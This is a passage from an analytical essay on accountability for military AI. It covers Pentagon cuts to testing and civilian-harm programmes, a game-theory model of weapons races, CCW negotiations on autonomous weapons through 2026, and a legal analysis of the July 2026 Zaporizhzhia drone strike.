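One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators couldn't directly read the water level in a crucial tank and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the reactor's core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she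 points out that managers had ignored recurring problems with the filters and had ordered valve tests that cut corners. The designers had also built a control room that hid what was happening.

Military competition could weaken accountability even where a government has promised human control. A government that wants faster attacks can keep an officer in the process but give him less time and information. He remains responsible on paper, so the government seems to have kept its promise, and his superiors can discipline him afterwards without asking who decided to speed up the attacks.

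Limiting a supervisor's choices does not necessarily make people blame the system's developer more. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 people supervised a simulated drone through ten critical situations while an AI system limited them to a choice of six, four or two actions, or to a single action. The number of options did not change how responsible they considered the AI and its developer. But the participants were judging their own situation, and a military investigator might reason differently.

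The American record contains less scapegoating than Elish's idea might suggest. After most of the mistaken attacks described earlier, including the Patriot shootdowns, superiors punished neither the operators nor the people who designed their equipment and training.

In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, Schwarz (2026) fears that people discussing "responsible AI" concentrate on whether a system meets legal and technical requirements and neglect what those who use force owe to the people it affects. Her warning is useful, though an army that stopped checking those requirements would be worse for civilians.

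### Cuts to testing and oversight

The Pentagon's operational testing office independently checks whether major weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. He said this would remove duplication and save money. The armed services still test their own weapons, but they are also waiting to receive the weapons they test.

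Memorandum 11 also dropped a requirement that military AI undergo several layers of review before deployment, though it kept the language of human accountability, according to Small Wars Journal. The Biden-era framework had banned some uses, singled out others for extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk, according to EPIC. The link to speed is explicit in this case because Trump's stated aim was faster adoption.

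Hegseth dismissed the services' top uniformed lawyers in February 2025 and said he did not want them to become roadblocks to the president's orders. The Intercept (2026) describes their removal as one of the ways he weakened safeguards for civilians. Commanders still have lawyers, but a lawyer who knows why those officers lost their jobs may hesitate to tell a commander that a strike is illegal.

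To prevent and investigate civilian deaths, the Pentagon launched a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan in 2022 and set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence the following year. Turse obtained an unreleased report on the centre for *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). The centre had 40 staff in January 2025 and nine by the end of the year. It had also scrapped a database of civilian harm and was developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. Before the cuts, it had trained 212 people from military commands and other agencies.

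Officials told Turse that the remaining staff could not investigate major incidents such as the American attack on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, which killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Wes Bryant, who had led the centre's harm assessments before losing his job, said the Pentagon kept the centre open mainly so it could claim to be following the law.

The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, examined how well the department had carried out the plan. Stars and Stripes (2026) reports that the inspector general found progress until 2025, when the acting policy chief and the secretary of the Army proposed major changes. Hegseth announced no decision on their proposals, but the Pentagon ended the funding. In May 2025 it also asked Congress to repeal part of the law behind the programme, according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon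 over civilian harm reduction program*. The request implies that officials knew the law still applied. Representative Adam Smith, a senior Democrat, later told an Army leader that the department was violating the law.

These cuts directly weakened accountability, because a general cannot discipline an officer for a death that the military has not established. On the day the inspector general's findings became public, the commander of the war in Iran said the United States could not corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The Intercept (2026) reported that the inspector general had noted that the military had stopped funding a database that could have helped to corroborate them.

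Just Security points out that the evaluation continued after the Pentagon's inspector general was suddenly dismissed and during the nearly year-long search for a successor, whose past links to the Trump administration raised doubts about his independence. The office still produced a critical report, though Bryant called it a whitewash.

It is harder to show that competition caused the cuts. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) draws on more than a dozen current and former national security officials, who described a wider change under Trump that included letting lower-ranking officials authorise lethal force and broadening the categories of targets. Hegseth's stated priority was "lethality", which could be a response to China but could equally be a view about how wars should be fought. He might have closed the programme even if China had no military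 AI.

In September 2026, allied governments met at NATO headquarters to discuss protecting civilians in combat, in a group that the United States had helped to found. *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reports that no American delegation attended. The allies face many of the same rivals as the United States, so competition did not force Washington to withdraw. There is good evidence that competition motivated faster AI adoption, but only weak evidence that it motivated the cuts to civilian protection.

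The effect on civilian deaths is also uncertain. The Pentagon acknowledged killing 153 civilians in 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). That count excludes deaths from its strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Current and former officials told Allam that the abandoned policies would almost certainly have reduced the harm. They may well be right, but a force that attacks more often will usually kill more civilians even if its precautions stay the same.

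### A game between two rivals

A hypothetical game can show when rivalry would make governments field a weapon too early. Two governments each decide whether to field a new autonomous weapon now or wait for more testing. If both wait, each gets 0. If only one fields the weapon, it gains 10 and its rival loses 15. If both field it, their advantages cancel out.

Suppose each fielded weapon has a 20% chance of causing an accident that does 100 units of harm, so the expected harm is 20 units. The government that fielded it bears a share *s* of that harm, for example through dead soldiers, compensation or lost votes. The rest falls on people whose losses neither government takes into account, such as villagers who live where the weapons are used.

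The table gives one government's expected result. If the rival waits, fielding is worth 10 − 20*s* and waiting is worth 0, so fielding is better when *s* is below 0.5. If the rival fields, fielding is worth −20*s* and waiting is worth −15, so fielding is better when *s* is below 0.75.

| Choices | *s* = 0.3 | *s* = 0.6 | *s* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It fields, rival waits | 4 | −2 | −6 |
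| It waits, rival fields | −15 | −15 | −15 |
| Both field | −6 | −12 | −16 |
| What happens | Both field | Both field or both wait | Both wait |

When *s* is 0.3, each government does better by fielding its weapon, whatever its rival does. Both therefore field their weapons and get −6 each, although each would have got 0 if both had waited. People outside the game have a larger expected loss, 28 from the two weapons.

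When *s* is 0.6, each government does best by matching its rival, whether that means waiting or fielding the weapons. A government should field them if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is above 40%, so an exaggerated intelligence report could start the race. When *s* is 0.8, waiting is better whatever the rival does.

Political scientists have long used games like this. In 1978, Robert Jervis applied the two kinds of rivalry found at 0.3 and 0.6 to arms races. In 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race to build the first advanced AI, where each team could go faster by taking fewer precautions. They found that the danger could increase when there were more teams or when teams knew more about each other's progress.

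The share *s* helps explain how competition could weaken accountability. Suppose one government bears 0.8 of the losses from its accidents and its rival bears 0.3. The rival fields autonomous weapons and gets 4, while the more accountable government waits and gets −15. It could improve its result to −6 by lowering its share to 0.3 and fielding them too. One way to lower the share is to stop counting the dead, investigating strikes and paying compensation. In this game, rivalry therefore gives a government a motive to dismiss its investigators, whether or not that was Hegseth's motive.

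A government can also test more. If testing halves the chance of an accident, the expected loss falls from 20 to 10. With *s* at 0.8, fielding is then worth 2 against a rival that waits and −8 against one that fields, so it is better than waiting in both cases. Accountability can therefore give a government a reason to finish testing a weapon before fielding it, without necessarily keeping it out of service.

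These results depend on the invented numbers, especially the loss from falling behind. If a government lost 30 instead of 15 by waiting while a rival fielded the weapons, it would always field them too, even if it bore all the losses from its own accidents. The prospect of an inquiry will do little to restrain leaders who believe that a short delay could lose them a war.

### Why armies may slow down anyway

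Soldiers have their own reasons to distrust an unfinished weapon. A weapon that attacks the wrong vehicles wastes ammunition, reveals its unit's position and may kill the people who launched it. Commanders answer to their superiors for these failures, so ordinary military discipline gives them a reason to demand proper tests. A government also gains nothing from fielding a weapon early if the weapon fails in its first battle.

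The Air Force acted on this incentive in 2003, when it curbed the Patriot batteries mid-war without waiting for a court. The future officers at West Point were also more sceptical of AI than the public. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, whereas the young people in the comparison group clearly leaned towards agreeing.

Chinese officers may have similar doubts. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles in 2024 and found that defence experts there questioned whether current AI systems were trustworthy enough for war. These doubts are some evidence against the assumption that a rival will field weapons regardless of their reliability, though they do not establish how the Chinese army tests its weapons.

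Military competition does not always reward recklessness, because a state that fields worse weapons sooner may lose. But that risk does much less to discourage recklessness when a weapon works well for the army using it and badly for everyone else. For example, a loitering munition that finds nine enemy tanks for every tractor it destroys could be a great military success. The army would lose one munition on the tractor, while the driver's family would suffer nearly all the other harm.

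In the game, the same weapon can have a different *s* for each kind of accident. *s* is high when the weapon kills the army's own soldiers, because their comrades know, their families can vote and their commander has to explain the deaths, but it may be close to zero when the weapon kills enemy civilians. A sensible army would therefore fix a fault that endangers its own troops, but might field the weapon without fixing one that endangers enemy civilians.

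Military incentives are especially bad at correcting mistakes the army never discovers. If a system wrongly marks a man as a militant and the strike kills him, the army may record a dead militant. The error then looks like a success, and engineers who use such records to improve the software could make it worse. A friendly-fire death is much harder to miss, because the unit will notice that one of its members is missing.

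Officers can still have good reasons to care about enemy civilians, including professional pride, respect for the law and the fear of creating new enemies. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, show that these reasons had support among senior American officers. They also report that the backlash over civilian deaths may lead to a partial restoration of the programme. If that happens, legislators, reporters and former officials will deserve much of the credit, because they kept asking about civilian deaths after the Pentagon had cut most of the staff assigned to do so.

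## What states agreed and refused in Geneva, 2013–2026

A treaty can give two rival governments a reason to trust each other when both would gain by waiting. Since 2013 states have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols include restrictions on mines and a ban on blinding lasers. Its 128 parties include the United States, Russia and China, so an agreement there could cover the strongest armies. But the parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

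Experts met informally from 2014, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and in 2016 the parties set up a formal expert group. In 2021, they failed to agree on a ban. Jeremy Kahn's *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots* (Fortune, 2021) lists the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel among the opponents. However, the same states had already agreed on a principle of accountability.

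### From responsible command to a human chain of command

In 2019 the CCW parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. One holds that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability can't pass to machines. Another calls for accountability in developing, deploying and using new weapons, which includes operating them within a "responsible chain of human command and control".

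The Hague Regulations and Additional Protocol I had required responsible command for the control of armed people. The phrase extends that requirement to the use of machines. An army complies if the people who choose the weapon's targets, launch it and supervise it all have superiors who can give them orders and hold them accountable for the result. According to a chair's summary described in Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work*, human operators and commanders apply the law of armed conflict through the chain of command.

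Governments that disagreed about a ban could easily accept this principle, because every organised army already has a chain of command. The principle does not specify what anyone in that chain must know about the weapon. If a munition destroys the villagers' bulldozer, the army can meet the principle by naming the lieutenant who launched it, his captain and the brigade commander, even if none of them could have foreseen the strike and no court could convict them.

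In 2023 the parties asked the expert group to formulate the elements of an "instrument" without deciding whether it would be binding. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft and revised it as states commented. The *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 (GGE on LAWS, 2025) has a separate section on responsibility. It repeats the phrase from 2019 but requires states to ensure "individual accountability", which an army can't satisfy by accepting blame as an institution. But this duty applies to the weapons' use, whereas the 2019 principle also covered their development.

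The same section calls for controls that people can understand, written guidance, and training in what the weapon can and can't do. All of these would help prove what a commander knew. If an officer's training covered the weapon's tendency to mistake tractors for tanks, he can't easily claim that nobody warned him.

States must also have effective "internal mechanisms" to investigate incidents that may have broken the law. The word "internal" would let armed forces keep investigating themselves, as the American military did after Kunduz and Kabul. In a later debate, Peru was willing to drop the word, according to the United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The section on responsibility gives victims no part in an investigation and does not require a state to publish the findings or pay compensation.

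Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed much of this section but argued that accountability means little unless people have meaningful control over the weapon. The campaign, a coalition of groups seeking a treaty, has a good point, because a commander who can neither predict what a weapon will do nor stop it may be unable to prevent a wrongful strike, even within a sound chain of command.

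### What the final session removed

By July 2026 the draft was stricter about how well the weapons must work. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it required them to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, terms the December version had not used.

States argued over these terms in the expert group's last session under its 2023 mandate, from 31 August to 4 September. According to the United Nations transcript, Australia wanted to add "adequately", because the terms have technical meanings and no weapon is perfectly predictable. Britain objected that none of the terms has a distinct legal meaning. It also thought "traceable" unnecessary beside "explainable", since both concern the ability to reconstruct how a system reached its output. Ukraine, which is at war and has reason to want new weapons quickly, defended predictability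 and reliability as "ordinary common sense". Its delegate argued that anyone responsible in a chain of command would want them.

On the last day the talks moved behind closed doors. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) summarises a Washington Post investigation that found American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text and forced the removal of several safeguards. The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the discussions, and neither government responded to its questions. Other accounts are consistent with the Post's. Le Poidevin, reporting for Reuters during the session, cited two diplomatic sources who described late American and Russian deletions, and Austria later complained publicly about last-minute changes by "a few delegations".

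The table compares the earlier drafts with what IANS, Human Rights Watch and the delegates reported about the adopted text.

| Subject | Drafts before the final session | Report adopted on 4 September |
|---|---|---|
| How the weapon performs | Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | All four terms removed; people must still be able to understand its anticipated effects |
| What the chain of command considers | A human's assessment of legal obligations, and ethical considerations | Ethical considerations removed, along with human review of targets that AI identifies |
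| Changes to a weapon already in service | New review if they significantly affect targeting | No agreement |
| Changes the weapon makes to its own mission | No significant changes without a human | No agreement |
| Stages covered | Design, development and use | References to design and development removed |
| Law that applies | International law, especially the law of armed conflict | Law of armed conflict, according to Human Rights Watch |
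| Human judgment and control | Needed to comply with the law | Kept |

Removing the words "predictable" and "reliable" would mostly affect recklessness cases. An army that had to ensure both qualities would need to find out how often a weapon errs and in what conditions. Prosecutors could then show that a commander had seen the error rate and knew that the harvest had made it worse. Without the requirement, careful armies would still test their weapons, but others could issue them without any figures, and their commanders could truthfully say they knew of no particular risk.

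The deletion does limited damage, because the adopted text still requires that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects. In den Bosch described this requirement to a preparatory meeting in September, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The deleted words could also have helped a commander's defence, since a commander has good reason to trust a weapon that his superiors have certified as reliable.

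Traceability and explainability matter when investigators examine a strike. A record of what the sensors detected and what appeared on the operator's screen can prove that a warning reached him. Without such a record, investigators depend on witnesses, who may remember events differently or have reason to protect themselves. Britain had proposed dropping only "traceable", but the final text omitted both terms.

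Human review of targets would have made the greatest difference to what prosecutors must prove. If someone looks at the bulldozer before the weapon fires, that person may know what it is and can be guilty of attacking it. Without that review, prosecutors have to prove what the commander knew when he chose a type of target, an area and a period of time.

But a duty to review every target would have amounted to a ban on autonomous weapons, which by definition attack without further human action. The December draft had a weaker requirement, that a human assess legal obligations with regard to the effects of "the identification, selection and engagement functions", which an officer could do before launch. If the Post was describing a later version of that clause, the deletion was less drastic than it sounds. A review also doesn't always prove much, because an officer can still say after a 20-second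 glance that he noticed nothing wrong.

Dropping ethical considerations has the least effect on a criminal case, because neglecting them is not a war crime. Even so, an officer who had to explain why he used a weapon near a village might have left a record of the dangers he had noticed. The change matters more to people who want armies to refrain from some lawful strikes.

American and French delegates both listed reviews of modified weapons among the subjects that still needed work. This gap could be serious, because an untested update can leave a commander relying on outdated error rates. The references to design and development would have drawn attention to the engineers and officials who often know most about a weapon's faults, and proposals to make companies liable also start with those stages. If the text covers only the law of armed conflict, it leaves out human rights law, which often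 gives families a stronger basis for demanding an investigation.

The session also produced a definition of lethal autonomous weapons that all the parties accepted. At the last open meeting, In den Bosch recorded how states understood it, according to a United Nations transcript. The definition covers a weapon because of what it can do, whatever its designers intended. It excludes a weapon that attacks only a specific group of targets that the attackers have determined, and the US directive draws the same line. An army therefore can't claim that an officer selected the bulldozer merely because he told the weapon to look for armoured vehicles.

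Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations. It had the chair record that even "must" only restates a state's existing duties, and that "control" does not mean constant, direct human control. Italy's delegate likewise described human judgment and control as something people exercise "directly or indirectly". On that reading, a commander could exercise control through settings chosen hours before the strike.

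### Whether existing law is enough

Reuters reported in March 2026 that the United States and Russia oppose new binding rules because they think existing law is enough. At the September meeting, Russia added that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. It called human control important but wanted each state to decide its form. The American delegate proposed further work on how existing rules apply, with states voluntarily describing their own practice. According to Le Poidevin, a senior diplomat said Washington had hardened its position over six months and wanted something closer to guidelines than a treaty.

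The case against a new treaty is serious. The law already forbids attacks on civilians and weapons that can't distinguish them from soldiers. Armies could each interpret a treaty full of undefined technical terms differently, and it could become outdated as the technology changes. India wants any new framework to allow legitimate research. Many states that want a treaty also accept that it would do little if the states with the strongest armies didn't join.

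The argument that existing law is sufficient is weaker on accountability than on the conduct of attacks. A strike can be unlawful under existing law without anyone being guilty of a crime, and the Rome Statute probably does not cover a commander who was merely reckless. Supporters of a treaty have a similar difficulty, because the Geneva drafts contained no new crime and did not change the mental element of any existing one.

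The ICRC agrees that existing law applies but thinks it needs additions. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It gives the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to move troops, which is a lawful target during the journey but may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. The ICRC's rule would make a commander's guilt easier to judge, because he would break it by sending an autonomous weapon to attack buses, whatever he knew about the passengers. The December draft had limited the weapons only to "military objects", and the July draft dropped even that limit.

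In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bonnie Docherty also asked for a ban on targeting people, but she urged states to adopt the draft and leave improvements to the negotiations. The organisation kept to this approach after the cuts. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), it regretted the report's omissions but considered the report a sufficient basis for a treaty.

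Support for negotiations grew quickly. In September 2025, 42 states declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft (see Varella 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*). By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 such states, 66 of them CCW parties. In November, the campaign published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The last figure is not quite comparable with the others, because Jurist, a legal news service, describes the 98 as states "supporting or open to" negotiating a binding instrument, but it still suggests that the opponents were a minority.

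### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). About a dozen states wanted to finish negotiations within a year. Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes how the proposal shrank as its supporters tried to win over Russia and the United States.

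By Thursday evening, states had put the text's main terms in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and later an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, the text included a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both the word "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

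The expert group will therefore spend 2027 and 2028 elaborating an instrument. Jurist reports that states will wait until they finish drafting to decide whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The new verb, "elaborate", does not rule out a treaty, but it commits nobody to one. Any party can block the text, or agree to it and then refuse to make it binding.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The ICRC regretted that it lacked a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Thöni's description is fair if the alternative was no further work, but the step is small compared with the 2023 mandate, which also left the instrument's status undecided.

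Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty must now pursue it outside the CCW. When the CCW failed to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, supporters of a ban wrote separate treaties in 1997 and 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither. India, South Korea and South Africa warned in September against splitting the talks this way, although South Africa wants a negotiating mandate. A separate treaty could set clear duties for commanders in the countries that joined it, but it would do much less for people living where the armies of non-member countries fight.

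Prosecutors will probably have no new international rule before 2028. A government that approves of the September elements, or of the words that others deleted, could put them into its own military orders now. An officer who disobeyed those orders could then be charged with dereliction.

### Declarations and spoken promises

States have also made promises about military AI outside the CCW. In 2023 the United States launched the non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than fifty states have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. Its statement on accountability closely follows the 2019 principle, calling for use within a responsible human chain of command and control. Under the declaration, states should also train the people who use or approve these systems to understand their limits, and let defence personnel audit how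 engineers built them. This would preserve some evidence of what a commander knew, though the declaration gives outsiders no right to see it.

The United States has since become warier even of non-binding texts. It voted for a UN resolution on military AI in 2024, but the following year it joined Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi in voting against a similar one. It objected that the resolution could lead towards global governance of the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. In February 2026 the United States and China declined to sign a non-binding declaration at a summit in Spain. Of the 85 countries there, 35 endorsed it, according to Pandey (2026), in *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*.

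Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

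Two years earlier, Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put this in writing. Bessent's version would cover far more decisions, but "involved" could describe an officer who examines every target or one who only switches the weapon on. Without a written text, neither army has any wording to put in its officers' orders, and nobody outside can check whether either army complies.

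## The July 2026 Zaporizhzhia strike under present law and proposed rules

On 6 July 2026, eight weeks before the Geneva experts finished their text, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city about 14 kilometres from the front. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48. Ukrainian investigators believe that the drone had no radio link to an operator and that its software was supposed to choose the exact point to hit. If they are right, nobody could watch the drone's approach or call it back after launch.

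### What investigators found

The regional governor reported two dead and nine wounded that evening, among them an eight-year-old boy, according to bigmir)net's *Удар по АЗС у Запоріжжі* (2026). The third victim apparently died later. The evidence about the drone's software came out seven weeks after the strike in a New York Times investigation, which relied on Ukrainian air defence commanders, drone experts and a forensic team. Most other accounts retell that investigation, so they don't independently confirm it.

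The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone that Russia builds in large numbers. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, describes it flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators who examined wreckage from this and other Molniya attacks found cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. They also found a Jetson Orin, a small computer that the American company Nvidia makes and that costs a few hundred dollars. Its contents were not encrypted, so experts could see the terrain images loaded for navigation and the code for the kinds of objects the drone would attack.

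The code that recognises propane tanks is the most important evidence that software was choosing targets, because it is much harder to explain in another way than the missing antenna or the Jetson computer. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) points out that a drone with no antenna may be flying to coordinates its crew entered before launch, but argues that such a drone would have no use for a Jetson. However, an earlier Russian drone used the same module to navigate through GPS jamming by comparing its camera images with stored terrain, so the computer alone does not prove that software was choosing targets.

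According to DroneXL, the crew sent the drone towards the petrol station, where the software would probably have picked out the propane tanks. It failed to get round an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there. The three people therefore seem to have died because of a navigation failure, which could also have happened to a drone on a fixed route, and not because the software selected them or mistook them for something else.

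CSIS researcher Kateryna Bondar called the strike the first documented killing of civilians by a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. "Fully autonomous" may be too strong. If the code confined the drone to the tanks at one station, the crew had arguably selected a specific group of targets, and the American directive would class it as semi-autonomous. If the drone could have gone on to look for tanks elsewhere in the city, it was autonomous.

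Public reports don't settle that question. They also don't identify the crew or the officer who approved the flight, or establish whether soldiers used the station, how earlier test flights had gone, or why the drone failed to clear the building. Meduza notes that the Times showed the wreckage of two other drones but not of the one that killed the three civilians. Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* says Russia has not publicly acknowledged the incident.

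Ukraine had apparently used drones without an operator link against soldiers in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that it sent ten quadcopters to the front in "Terminator Mode". The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy disclosed the test to New Scientist. AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying "Everything it sees will be killed", and that his company has not repeated the trial. The drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, according to Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, though Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the report as unconfirmed.

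Enemy soldiers are lawful targets, so the Bakhmut test may have been lawful. But a drone that attacks everyone it sees will also attack a wounded man, a soldier with his hands up or a villager who stayed behind. The commander needed good grounds to believe that none of them was in the area. The drones sent back no video, so he couldn't use footage to check whether he had been right.

### The people who launched the drone

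A war crimes case against the Zaporizhzhia crew would depend mainly on whether the petrol station was a military objective and what the crew believed about it. If it was a civilian object and they knew that, they committed a war crime by launching the drone. The Rome Statute makes it a crime to direct an attack at a civilian object, whether or not the weapon reaches it, so the crash would be no defence. The software's choice of one tank over another would not be a defence either, because people had chosen the station.

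Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the deaths, since the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". The question is difficult if prosecutors charge the crew with attacking civilians. It matters much less if they charge an attack on a civilian object, because that charge does not require anyone to have chosen a victim. The families might still object to a verdict that concerns a petrol station and takes account of the deaths mainly in the sentence. His argument is stronger for a drone that searches a whole district for its target.

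Petrol stations are civilian objects unless their military use makes them objectives, and a court would have to apply this test to both armies. Zaporizhzhia's acting mayor, Regina Kharchenko, told Paton Walsh, Wright and colleagues in *Russia’s new target* (2026) that the stations had no military significance. The defence expert Viktor Kevliuk says in the Kyiv Independent's *Russian drone attacks make stopping for gas in Ukraine a deadly gamble* (2026) that Ukrainian troops rely "heavily" on commercial stations behind the front, but he still thinks the Russian campaign is aimed mainly at civilians. Russian media reported Ukrainian attacks on 19 stations in Russia's Belgorod region over five days in July, and a former Ukrainian security officer defended such attacks by saying that Russian troops refuel there.

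Military use of the network doesn't make every station a target. Attackers must judge each one, and Additional Protocol I, which binds both Russia and Ukraine, requires them to presume that an object that normally serves civilians is civilian if they are in doubt. Kharchenko counted 54 strikes on the city's petrol stations in the 24 days to 27 July, and Ukrainian officials counted more than 200 stations hit across the country in June and July. The pattern suggests that someone was targeting petrol stations as a category, but it doesn't prove what the crew knew about this one, which the crew's targeting data might show. An entry about army trucks queuing at the pumps would help the defence, and a list of every station in the city would help the prosecution.

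If the station was a lawful target, the case becomes much harder, because ICC prosecutors would have to prove that the crew knew the expected civilian harm would be clearly excessive. Kharchenko's 54 strikes killed four people and injured 29, and the strike on 6 July seems to account for three of those deaths. That is about one injury for every two strikes, but deaths were rare. Most of these strikes also came after 6 July, so they are weak evidence of what the crew could have expected that day. They are better evidence against officers who let the campaign continue.

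Ukrainian courts are the most realistic forum because they can try an absent defendant. The ICC has jurisdiction over war crimes on Ukrainian territory, but it can't hold a trial until the accused is in custody, and Russia doesn't extradite its citizens. Ukraine's criminal code also sets a lower standard for intent than the ICC's, since it covers a person who foresees a harmful result and consciously accepts it. Ukrainian authorities have opened a criminal case over another petrol-station strike, which killed three people near Kryvyi Rih in August, according to Regionews.UA's *На Дніпропетровщині відкрили справу через загибель людей на АЗС* (2026). A conviction in absentia would give the families a public judgment, though probably nobody would go to prison.

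### The officers above the crew

An officer who picked the station or ordered the launch could be charged with ordering the crime. Command responsibility could apply to an officer who knew what the crews were doing and let them continue, but only if the crews committed a war crime. If the station was a lawful target and the crash was an accident, no one is liable under the doctrine.

If the crew did attack a civilian object, its superiors would find it hard to plead ignorance. Russia began test flights of AI-guided Molniyas in May, according to DroneXL. Local air defence officials said that the tests had concentrated on petrol pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment offices. Someone must have trained the software on those objects, assigned the flights and looked at the results. Paton Walsh and colleagues report that Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, also posted a video of nine strikes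 on petrol stations in the Kharkiv and Sumy regions. A general can hardly say he was unaware of a campaign that his own army publicised, although nothing published connects Rubicon with the deaths in Zaporizhzhia.

Prosecutors would want the orders, the test reports and messages between the crews and their headquarters. They would also need to establish who could have stopped the flights, because a testing team may not answer to the officer who commands the surrounding troops.

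The ICC has already treated a Russian bombing campaign in this way. In 2024 its judges issued arrest warrants for four senior figures, including Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff, over strikes on Ukraine's electricity network. They found reasonable grounds to believe that Gerasimov was responsible for, among other things, ordering the strikes and failing to control his forces. A prosecutor who treated the strikes on petrol stations as a single campaign would not have to explain what the software in one drone had done.

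### What Russian discipline would punish

The Russian army could investigate the strike faster than any court, since it has the crew, the launch records and the test results. Any punishment would depend on whether the crew had disobeyed its superiors. If the crew attacked the petrol station as ordered, it committed no breach of discipline, and its superiors would be more likely to reprimand it for losing a drone short of its target than for killing three civilians. Corn's defence of command assumes that superiors want the law obeyed; if they do not, even a thoroughly disciplined force can attack petrol stations every day.

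The Russian army may still learn from the crash. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, told the Times that the Russians were looking for the system's mistakes in order to fix them. A drone that navigates better is less likely to hit an apartment building and more likely to reach the propane tanks. That would have saved the people by the wall but would put drivers at the pumps in greater danger.

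### Russia's duty to repair the harm

State responsibility depends on whether Russian forces launched the drone and whether an unlawful act by Russia caused the deaths. Neither question requires an explanation of the software. Under Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, whatever weapon they use. The families also have a broader basis for a claim than the law on targeting, because the invasion was itself unlawful. In 2022 the UN General Assembly recognised that Russia must make reparation for the injury it had caused. On that basis, Russia would owe compensation even if soldiers had been refuelling at the station.

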